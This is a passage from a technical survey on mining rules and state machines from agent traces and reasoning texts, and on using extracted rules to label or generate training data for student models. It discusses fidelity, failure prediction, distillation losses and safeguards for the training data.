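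Cho and colleagues therefore also tested whether their machines reject bad traces. The machines rejected all random traces and at least 99.9 percent of shuffled ones. This shows that they don't simply accept every trace, but the test is easy when traces are long, because a single forbidden pair is enough to reject a trace. Even if a machine allowed 90 percent of the pairs in shuffled traces, a 50-step trace would pass less than 1 percent of the time. Changes to a single step are harder to detect, and the machines rejected between 77 and 100 percent of traces changed this way, depending on the dataset.

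Fidelity is a stricter test than acceptance because the machine must predict the next step. The table compares the machine's most likely next step with the actual one. Skill is measured against a baseline that always predicts the most common step.

| Dataset | Fitness | Most common step | Machine | Skill | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 0.999 | 49.1% | 65.7% | 0.33 | 85.0% |
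| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1.000 | 33.0% | 61.8% | 0.43 | 81.2% |
| tau2-bench airline | 1.000 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 0.55 | 79.6% |
| tau2-bench retail | 1.000 | 27.4% | 72.6% | 0.62 | 80.7% |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 1.000 | 26.2% | 81.1% | 0.74 | – |
| Mind2Web (web tasks) | 1.000 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 | – |

Fitness is nearly the same in every row, while skill ranges from 0 to 0.74. On Mind2Web, the machine accepts every new trace in full but predicts no better than always guessing the most common step. The LSTM does better on the first four datasets, which shows that earlier steps contain information that the latest step does not.

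The table leaves out SWE-smith, another coding dataset, for which Cho and colleagues report 100 percent for the machine and 85.8 percent for the LSTM. Elsewhere they find that the latest step in SWE-smith leaves 0.63 bits of uncertainty about the next one, so a machine that uses only the latest step could not get a perfect score. The figures may come from different ways of encoding the steps.

The figures in the table overstate how well the machines describe an agent, because the steps include replies from tools and users. In tau2-bench retail, a request for order details always leads to a reply from the tool, so predicting that reply reveals nothing about the model. In the SWE-agent logs, about half of all steps are messages with the "user" role, which mostly carry the output of commands. If both predict all of these correctly, the machine is right on only about a third of the remaining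 steps and the LSTM on about 70 percent. An analyst who wants to describe the model should score only the steps the model chose.

A related problem appears when Cho and colleagues compare the four models that produced the tau2-bench traces: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A machine built from one model's traces has an average fitness of 0.96 to 0.99 on another's. They infer that the structure comes mostly from the tools, tasks and prompts around the model. That seems right, and it limits what we can learn from the arrows. Rules that fit four models equally well do not describe any one of them, just as rules mined from true labels describe the data rather than the model. The models differ in how often they take each arrow, which fitness does not measure.

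### Predicting which runs will fail

Fitness also does not predict failure, since failed and successful runs score alike. Cho and colleagues measured failure prediction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. For fitness it was about 0.50, the same as guessing. They got better predictions from measurements of what happened in each state, such as how often the run visited it, how long the messages were, how many errors occurred, and how improbable each step was. A classifier of 200 small decision trees combined these measurements and reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tau2-bench telecom, 0.80 on SWE-agent and 0.70 on SWE-smith.

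Most of this success does not depend on the machine. In a matched comparison on SWE-agent, measurements organised by state scored 0.813, while those of the plain sequence scored 0.793. On telecom, a small neural network scored 0.969 with the machine's states and 0.962 without them. The states add a little information fairly consistently, but the 200 trees that use this information can't be read as a rule list.

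Cho and colleagues also tried a human-readable monitor that uses two thresholds to flag a SWE-agent run as likely to fail when the run keeps cycling through the same states. On average, it fires when a run is 32 percent complete. Its precision is 85.9 percent, its recall 95.5 percent and its F1 score 0.904. But 84.3 percent of these runs fail, so flagging every run would give an F1 score of 0.914, as Cho and colleagues note. The same figures imply that the monitor flags about 84 percent of the runs that go on to succeed, so using it to stop runs early would lose most of the successes.

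### Patterns in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can also be mined as a sequence. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,376 such texts from DeepSeek-R1-0528 and a smaller model trained to imitate it. The models were writing programs, predicting what programs would output, fixing bugs, and translating code between programming languages. Two other language models divided each text into passages and labelled each passage with one of eight actions, such as "solution design", "knowledge retrieval" or "verification". On a sample, these labels agreed with those of human annotators (kappa = 0.82).

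Yin and colleagues then merged repeated labels and mined the sequences for patterns. Some patterns were typical of a task. For example, "understanding, later design, later planning, later verification" occurred in 91 percent of DeepSeek-R1's texts on writing programs and 17 percent of its other texts. Other patterns were more common in either valid or invalid reasoning. When the smaller model wrote programs, "verification, planning, verification" occurred in 46.6 percent of valid texts and 19.6 percent of invalid ones. Alternation between knowledge retrieval and design occurred in 15.9 percent of valid texts and 56.4 percent of invalid ones.

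Invalid texts are longer, which gives any pattern more chances to occur. Length may explain part of the second contrast, but it cannot explain the first, because that pattern is rarer in the longer texts. The definition of "valid" is a bigger concern. Three language models judged whether each text was consistent and moved coherently towards a solution, and people decided the unclear cases. A text that keeps returning to its design looks incoherent almost by definition, so the patterns may partly restate the judges' criteria, and they do not show which texts led to correct programs.

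Two experiments used the patterns to change what models do. In one, Yin and colleagues added advice based on the patterns to the prompt, and accuracy rose in all 16 combinations of model and task, by 0.2 to 7 percentage points. They did not test whether general advice of similar length would have helped as much. In the other, a program stopped the model's reasoning when signs of the bad patterns appeared and asked for an answer. This saved 30 to 69 percent of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points, so at least some of the reasoning it cut off was useful. They did not compare this method with stopping at a fixed length, so it is unclear how much the patterns contributed to the savings.

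A reliable pattern in a model's written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces the answer, because the reasoning is also text the model generates. If "verification" usually comes just before a correct answer, the model may have relied on the check, or it may have written the check only because such texts usually contain one, and would have given the same answer without it. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat their patterns as regularities in the text, not as direct evidence of the model's mechanisms.

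An agent's written thoughts sometimes visibly contradict its actions. In one run that Bouzenia and Pradel describe, RepairAgent had found a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but submitted an empty one. In the same step it wrote that all tests had passed, and in the next step it wrote that the bug was still there. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5, so such errors may be rarer with current models. Counting visible mismatches reveals only part of the problem, though, because a written thought can fit the next action without having influenced it.

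The intervention tests described earlier also apply to verification passages. An analyst can remove a passage or plant an error in it, let the model continue from there, and compare the new answers with those that follow the original text. If the answers change, the model relies on the passage. If they stay the same, the passage may have had no effect, or the model may have repeated the check later, so the analyst would have to look for a second check and remove that as well.

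## Using extracted rules to generate training data, and what is lost

A rule list that runs without the original model (the teacher) can label training data for another model (the student). The student learns about the teacher only through the rules, so anything the extraction left out or got wrong will also be missing or wrong in the student's training data.

### From teacher to rules to data to student

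An analyst extracts rules from the teacher, uses them to produce labelled examples, trains the student on those examples, and compares the student with the teacher. There are two ways to produce the examples:

- **Rules label existing inputs.** The company with the login network may have thousands of old sessions that the network never processed. The analyst applies the rule list to each session and stores its output.
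- **Rules generate the inputs as well.** For "F then D, alert", a program writes a failed password and a download, puts random events before, between and after them, and labels the session "alert". For text, a language model can write a review around a mined phrase.

Training the student directly on the teacher's outputs, known as distillation, avoids the losses of rule extraction. Extracting rules first, though, lets people read them and correct or delete some before training starts. It also lets people share the resulting data with someone who is not allowed to run the teacher or cannot afford to. UNRAVEL's rules lack this second advantage because applying them to new text requires the network.

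*Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with rules, recommends using rules to generate training data for models that must work where the rules are unavailable, such as on a small device. In its example, university admission rules label invented applicants as admitted or not and list each missing requirement. The same rules later grade the model's answers and stay in use as an independent check. People wrote these rules rather than extracting them from a network, and the evidence so far is one demonstration run without measurements.

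Deleting a bad rule does not always stop the student from learning it. Suppose an analyst removes "this film, negative" from a list of rules and uses the rest to label real reviews. If those rules still label most reviews containing "this film" as negative, the student can learn the shortcut from the labels.

### Where the losses occur

| What is lost | Step that causes the loss | Effect on the training data |
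|---|---|---|
| Exceptions below the minimum support | Mining | A broader rule gives them the wrong label |
| Cases that no rule covers | Building the rule list | They get the default label or drop out |
| The teacher's probabilities | Storing one output per input | 0.51 and 0.99 both become "alert" |
| Interactions between patterns | Selecting rules, or generating from one rule at a time | The label fits one pattern but not the combination |
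| The natural mix of lengths, gaps and contexts | Generating inputs | Rare sequences become common, and common ones rare |

At a minimum support of 3, the miner misses the exception in session 8 of the login example. The one-rule list ("F then D, alert", otherwise "ok") therefore labels every LFRD session "alert", although the teacher outputs "ok". Labeling twenty more LFRD sessions with the rule would add twenty more wrong examples to the training data, whereas labeling them with the teacher would reveal the exception.

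A rare rule can also lose influence after the miner finds it. *Knowledge, Rules and Their Embeddings* (Huang and Raza, 2026) describes a way to train a network on rules alone that weights each rule's error in proportion to the rule's strength, such as its confidence or support. If support is the weight, a rule found in 1 percent of sequences counts a fiftieth as much as one found in half of them.

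The analyst has two poor options for cases that no rule covers. In the one-rule list, the sessions LD, DF and LR match only the default. If the analyst drops them, every remaining session has the label "alert", and a student that always outputs "alert" fits the data perfectly. If the analyst keeps them as "ok", they are treating the absence of a matching rule as evidence about the teacher's output.

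Distillation normally passes on the teacher's probabilities. In the version that Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use, the student minimises

loss = −τ² Σⱼ *t*ⱼ log *s*ⱼ

Here *t*ⱼ and *s*ⱼ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for output *j*. The temperature τ divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities, and higher values make each model's probabilities more even. At τ = 1, if the teacher gives "alert" a probability of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the student also gives it 0.6. A rule's label replaces the 0.6 with 1, which trains the student to be certain. Attaching the teacher's average probability to each rule restores part of the information, but every session the rule decides then gets the same value.

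Generated data can lose interactions even when the rule list contains them. Of the 340 possible sessions of up to four events, 78 contain "F then D", and 6 of those also contain "L then R". The two-rule list from earlier, with "L then R, ok" in first place, gives "ok" for all six. A generator that writes sessions for one rule at a time labels them "alert" if it produces them for the "F then D" rule. Running each finished session through the whole list corrects these labels, but it cannot restore an interaction that the list never captured.

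The generator also changes how often each kind of session occurs. In the company's log, one in five sessions with "F then D" is LFRD. A generator that draws evenly from the 78 possible sessions with "F then D" produces it once in 78. If LFRD were the only session on which the one-rule list and the network disagreed, they would agree on 339 of the 340 possible sessions but on only 7 of the 8 real ones. Testing the list on generated data would therefore greatly understate how often it disagrees with the network on real sessions.

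### How far the student can be from the teacher

Suppose the rules and the teacher agree on 90 percent of inputs from some distribution, and the student and the rules agree on 95 percent of inputs from the same distribution. With two possible outputs, every input falls into one of four groups:

| | Student agrees with rules | Student disagrees with rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules agree with teacher** | Student agrees with teacher | Student disagrees with teacher |
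| **Rules disagree with teacher** | Student disagrees with teacher | Student agrees with teacher |

Let *x* be the share of inputs in the bottom right group. The bottom left group then has 10% − *x* and the top right group 5% − *x*, which leaves 85% + *x* for the top left. The student agrees with the teacher in the top left and bottom right groups:

agreement = (85% + *x*) + *x* = 85% + 2*x*

Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 5 percent, the student and the teacher agree on 85 to 95 percent of inputs. They reach 95 percent only if every departure from the rules corrects an error in the rules. If the student's departures have nothing to do with the rules' errors, *x* is 5 percent of 10 percent, and agreement is 86 percent. With more than two outputs, the student can differ from both the rules and the teacher, but the limits stay the same. For any two agreement rates *a* and *b*, the general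 form is

*a* + *b* − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|

Fidelity depends on the inputs, so the bound fails if the two rates are measured on different input distributions. A student that matches the rules on 95 percent of generated sessions may match them much less often on real ones.

High agreement can also arise without any transfer from teacher to student, because two models that are usually right agree on most inputs. To test for this, Stanton and colleagues train another student in the same way from a different teacher. If that student agrees with the first teacher as often as the first student does, the agreement comes from both models being good at the task.

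A student can fail to match its teacher even when it learns from the teacher directly. Stanton and colleagues took a small network that recognised handwritten digits and trained a second network of the same design on its outputs for a very large set of images. The two agreed on over 99 percent of test images. With ResNet-56, a bigger network that sorts pictures into 100 classes, a student of the same design agreed with its teacher far less often. Adding computer-generated images labelled by the teacher helped only modestly. A short rule list is simpler to learn than ResNet-56, so a student will probably match the rules more closely than it would match such a teacher. If it does, most of the gap between student and teacher comes from the extraction.

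Researchers disagree about whether matching the teacher more closely makes the student better at its task. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between fidelity and the benefit of distillation on small datasets, although fidelity never reached 100 percent. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation for language models on mathematical and commonsense reasoning. Both results could be right, because the first study counts how often the top outputs match, while the second compares the wording of written answers.

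### When a student does better than its rules

A student model can be more accurate than the rules that labelled its data, because training averages out errors that look like noise. Suppose 1,000 sessions should all be labelled "alert", but the rules label 100 of them "ok". If the student cannot distinguish those 100 from the rest, its best prediction is "alert" for every session, which is correct for all 1,000.

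However, rules make systematic errors. The rule "F then D" mislabels LFRD every time, and a student that uses the order of events can learn this error as easily as anything else in the data. No example contradicts the label, so more data from the same rules reinforces the mistake. A rule's errors look like noise only if the student cannot detect what triggers them, or has too little capacity or training to learn the pattern.

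A student model's prior knowledge can sometimes overcome a systematic error in the rules. Murdoch and Szlam's phrase list classified "a big, gorgeous, mind-blowing, breath-taking mess" as negative because of its last word. A student pretrained on large amounts of text represents "gorgeous" much like other words of praise, which other rules label positive, so it may classify the sentence correctly. But the same knowledge could stop the student from learning an odd association that the teacher really has, such as treating "this film" as negative, which would make the student more accurate but less faithful to the teacher.

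### Rules as labellers

An experiment from 2022 tested whether automatic rules help a student when true labels are scarce. Pryzant, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Rule Induction for Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning*, used nine text-classification tasks and kept the labels for only 5 percent of the training texts. They fitted simple models to the labelled texts, either a weighted sum of words and phrases or decision trees with at most three levels, and converted these into rules that may also give no answer. BERT then learned from the labelled texts and, in alternation, from a component that combined BERT's own predictions with the rules on the unlabelled texts. The table gives averages over the nine tasks:

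| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on the labelled texts only | 76.7 |
| Snuba (automatic rules label the other texts) | 77.0 |
| BERT trained on its own predictions, without rules | 77.9 |
| BERT trained with automatic rules and its own predictions | 79.1 |
| ASTRA (similar training with rules written by people) | 80.7 |

Snuba, an earlier program, is closest to simply labelling data with rules and training on the result, and it added only 0.3 points to plain BERT. The more elaborate method added 2.4 points, but about half of that gain was possible without any rules. The 79.1 figure is also for the best of three variants.

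The rules helped only after filtering. One filter let a rule label a text only if the text resembled a training text with the same label. Pryzant and colleagues removed all filters on four tasks, and on three of them the model did slightly worse than plain BERT. On a task about whether drugs cause diseases, for instance, the F1 score was 54.9 without filters, the same as plain BERT's to one decimal place, and 57.2 with the similarity filter. A rule that is reliable on the texts it came from can evidently lower performance when it labels other kinds of text.

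Some true labels also protected the student from wrong rules, which it could not have detected without those labels. When Pryzant and colleagues swapped the rules for film reviews with those for a chemistry task, the F1 score fell by only 0.9 points on film reviews and 4.2 on chemistry. The share of the decision that came from rules dropped from 48 to 21 percent, so the system had largely learned to ignore them.

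All of these rules came from labelled data rather than a teacher network, so the scores measure task accuracy but do not show whether rules can transfer a particular model's behaviour.

### A network rebuilt from its rules

Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, did start with a trained network. They fitted a decision tree to its outputs, turned the tree into rules, and compiled the rules into a new network with a fixed structure. The new network multiplies the values of a rule's conditions to represent "and". For two rules with the same output, it represents "or" by

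*P*(*A* or *B*) = *P*(*A*) + *P*(*B*) − *P*(*A*)*P*(*B*)

The rebuilt network is the rules in another form and is not trained on data generated from them, so its accuracy shows the loss from extraction without any additional loss from training a student.

| Stage | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules, compiled | 89% (14 rules) | 72% (31 rules) |
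| Selected rules, compiled | 92% (4 rules) | 73% (8 rules) |

Extraction lowered accuracy by 5 points on both tasks. Dropping rules recovered some of the loss, but the breast-cancer gain is small. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 171 patients, which would make the gain about five more patients classified correctly. Alsowail and colleagues tried removing each rule, each pair and each triple, 469 combinations in all, and the best removal also reached 92 percent. If they compared the combinations on the same test patients, some of that improvement is due to chance.

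Choosing rules by accuracy can also lower their fidelity, but Alsowail and colleagues give no figure for fidelity, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Generating rare cases

Rules can also indicate which new inputs a model needs, while the labels come from another source. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera deliberately trained an image model on very few examples of certain vehicles. They then used three rule-learning programs to describe the images the model got wrong. Under one of the resulting rules, an image is hard if it contains a utility bike facing north.

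For each of four rare vehicle types, the researchers generated 500 images that fitted the rules, added them to the original data, and trained the model further. Recall rose from 80 to 94 percent for urban bicycles, from 86 to 96 percent for sports motorcycles, from 91 to 96 percent for specialised buses, and from 92 to 98 percent for off-road cars. A second round aimed at utility bikes raised recall for urban bicycles to 98 percent. Other classes lost at most about one percentage point.

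With real photographs, overall accuracy rose from 80.3 to 90.6 percent, and accuracy on leisure vehicles rose from 62 to 90 percent. The training set also grew from 3,634 to 5,500 images, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Accuracy on vans fell from 88 to 86 percent, probably because the model now assigned more images to similar-looking classes that had gained examples.

If one of these rules is poor, the researchers waste effort on unhelpful images, but the rule cannot introduce wrong labels, because the labels came from the image generator or the photo collection. Finding the model's errors requires true labels. An analyst who wants to copy a teacher can use the teacher's outputs instead, and generate more of the inputs on which the rules and the teacher disagree.

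*CircuitSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the contributions of the rules and the teacher separately. The researchers had a large language model write 100,000 outlines, each specifying the facts that a text should contain. They fitted a probability model to the outlines and built in logical constraints so that it can never produce a forbidden combination. They then adjusted its probabilities to make rare combinations more common, and a smaller language model wrote texts from new outlines. The results below are for a benchmark of short texts about facts. Bits per token measures how poorly a student trained on the generated texts predicts text, so lower is better.

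| Source of the texts | Valid | Rare combinations covered | Student's bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 76.4% | 15.2% | 2.65 |
| Constraints without the teacher's outlines | 100% | 10.5% | 2.98 |
| Teacher's outlines without built-in constraints | 88.4% | 38.2% | 2.15 |
| Full method | 100% | 52.1% | 2.08 |

When constraints alone guided generation, every output obeyed the rules, but a student trained on those outputs did worse than one trained on unconstrained text. Valid data can still have an unnatural mix of cases. Most of the improvement came from the teacher's outlines, which preserve how often facts occur together. The constraints mattered much more on logic puzzles: adding them to the teacher's outlines raised validity from 32.5 to 100 percent and lowered the student's bits per token from 2.95 to 2.35. Even the full method missed about half of the rare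 combinations in both tests. The constraints came from each dataset's specification, not from mined patterns.

### Training on what the rules miss

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, reversed the usual approach by training students mostly on examples that the rules do not cover. The students were language models that predicted what happens after an action in three text environments: science experiments, online shopping and crafting in a game. GPT-5-mini wrote the rules as short programs to correct the students' errors. Zhao and colleagues then kept every training example on which no rule was active and sampled the others with a probability proportional to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of active rules. This left 35 to 60 percent of the data. The label was always the true next state.

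| Environment and student | All data, no rules | Selected data, no rules | Selected data with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, Llama 1B | 64.4% | 61.7% | 68.3% |
| Science, Qwen 4B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 71.0% |
| Shopping, Llama 1B | 47.5% | 45.9% | 92.2% |
| Shopping, Qwen 4B | 47.3% | 46.1% | 92.6% |
| Crafting, Llama 1B | 80.5% | 75.4% | 87.7% |
| Crafting, Qwen 4B | 90.1% | 85.1% | 88.4% |

With the rules, the student trained on selected data beat training on all the data in five of six cases, but without them it did worse in five of six. In the crafting environment, Zhao and colleagues also compared their selection with random samples of the same size. The students did about equally well on their own, and the rule-guided selection had an advantage only when the rules stayed in use. Leaving out examples the rules cover makes sense if the rules will handle those cases later, but a student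 that works without the rules needs those examples too.

The selection method can miss exceptions because it counts a rule as active if the rule gives the correct answer any nonzero score, even a negative one. LFRD would therefore count as covered by "F then D", although the rule gives the wrong output, and the method would be less likely to select LFRD. The final rules also made such errors on development data. When one of them was active, it scored a wrong answer above the correct one 7 to 14 percent of the time, depending on the setting. Selecting examples that the rules get wrong, as well as those they do not cover, would solve this.

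These experiments start from true labels, rules about numerical fields, programs written by a language model, or constraints known in advance. None of them mines sequential patterns from a trained model and then trains a new model on data generated from the resulting rules. A direct test would train two students on the same sequences, one using the teacher's outputs as labels and the other using the outputs of a mined rule list. Comparing both students with the teacher on new, real sequences would show how much is lost by using the rules' labels instead of the teacher's.

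### Repeating the loop

If the student becomes the next teacher, the losses can accumulate. When the rules mislabel LFRD as "alert", a student that copies them makes the same error. An analyst who extracts rules from this student cannot find the exception at any threshold, because the student does not contain it.

Chance can remove exceptions that are common enough to pass the threshold on average. Suppose the pattern that marks an exception occurs in 1 percent of real sequences, and each round uses 1,000 new sequences with a minimum support of 10. The expected count is 10, so the pattern falls below the threshold in about 46 percent of rounds. Even if every round that finds the pattern passes it on perfectly, the exception has about a 5 percent chance of surviving five rounds.

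The agreement bound weakens in the same way. If every round has 90 percent agreement between teacher and rules and 95 percent between rules and student, each round can add 15 points of disagreement. After three rounds, the bound guarantees only 55 percent agreement with the original teacher. The scores within each round would stay the same, so the analyst has to keep the original teacher, or at least its stored outputs, and compare every new student with it.

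Repeated training is not always harmful. Pryzant and colleagues' system alternates between training BERT and training the component that combines BERT with the rules, but it uses the true labels in every round, which limits how far errors can spread.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to keep real data in the training set, with true labels if the student should be accurate or the teacher's outputs if it should be faithful. Huang and Raza propose training on raw data and rules together because rules summarise the main relations and can miss finer ones. But real data is not enough if the generated examples contradict it. One real LFRD session labelled "ok" will have little influence beside a hundred generated ones labelled "alert". The analyst should search for such conflicts and correct or remove the generated examples.

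If the teacher is available, it can relabel the generated inputs. The rules then decide only which inputs the student sees, so a wrong rule no longer produces wrong labels. Any input on which a rule and the teacher disagree may also reveal an exception that the analyst can add to the list. But relabelling brings back any shortcut the analyst deliberately deleted from the rules, so inputs affected by a deliberate change should keep their edited labels.

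The data should include sequences that no rule covers, and covered sequences where the teacher's label differs from the rules' label. Keeping only examples with confident labels lowered the score in all eight comparisons made by Pryzant and colleagues, by up to 2.8 points. Uncovered sequences need labels from the teacher or a person, because the default output is only a guess.

Finally, the analyst should compare the student with both the rules and the teacher network on the same held-out real sequences, and report results for rare groups separately. On the eight sessions, a student that has perfectly learned the one-rule list agrees with the rules on all eight and with the network on seven. Only the comparison with the network shows that the student gets LFRD wrong.
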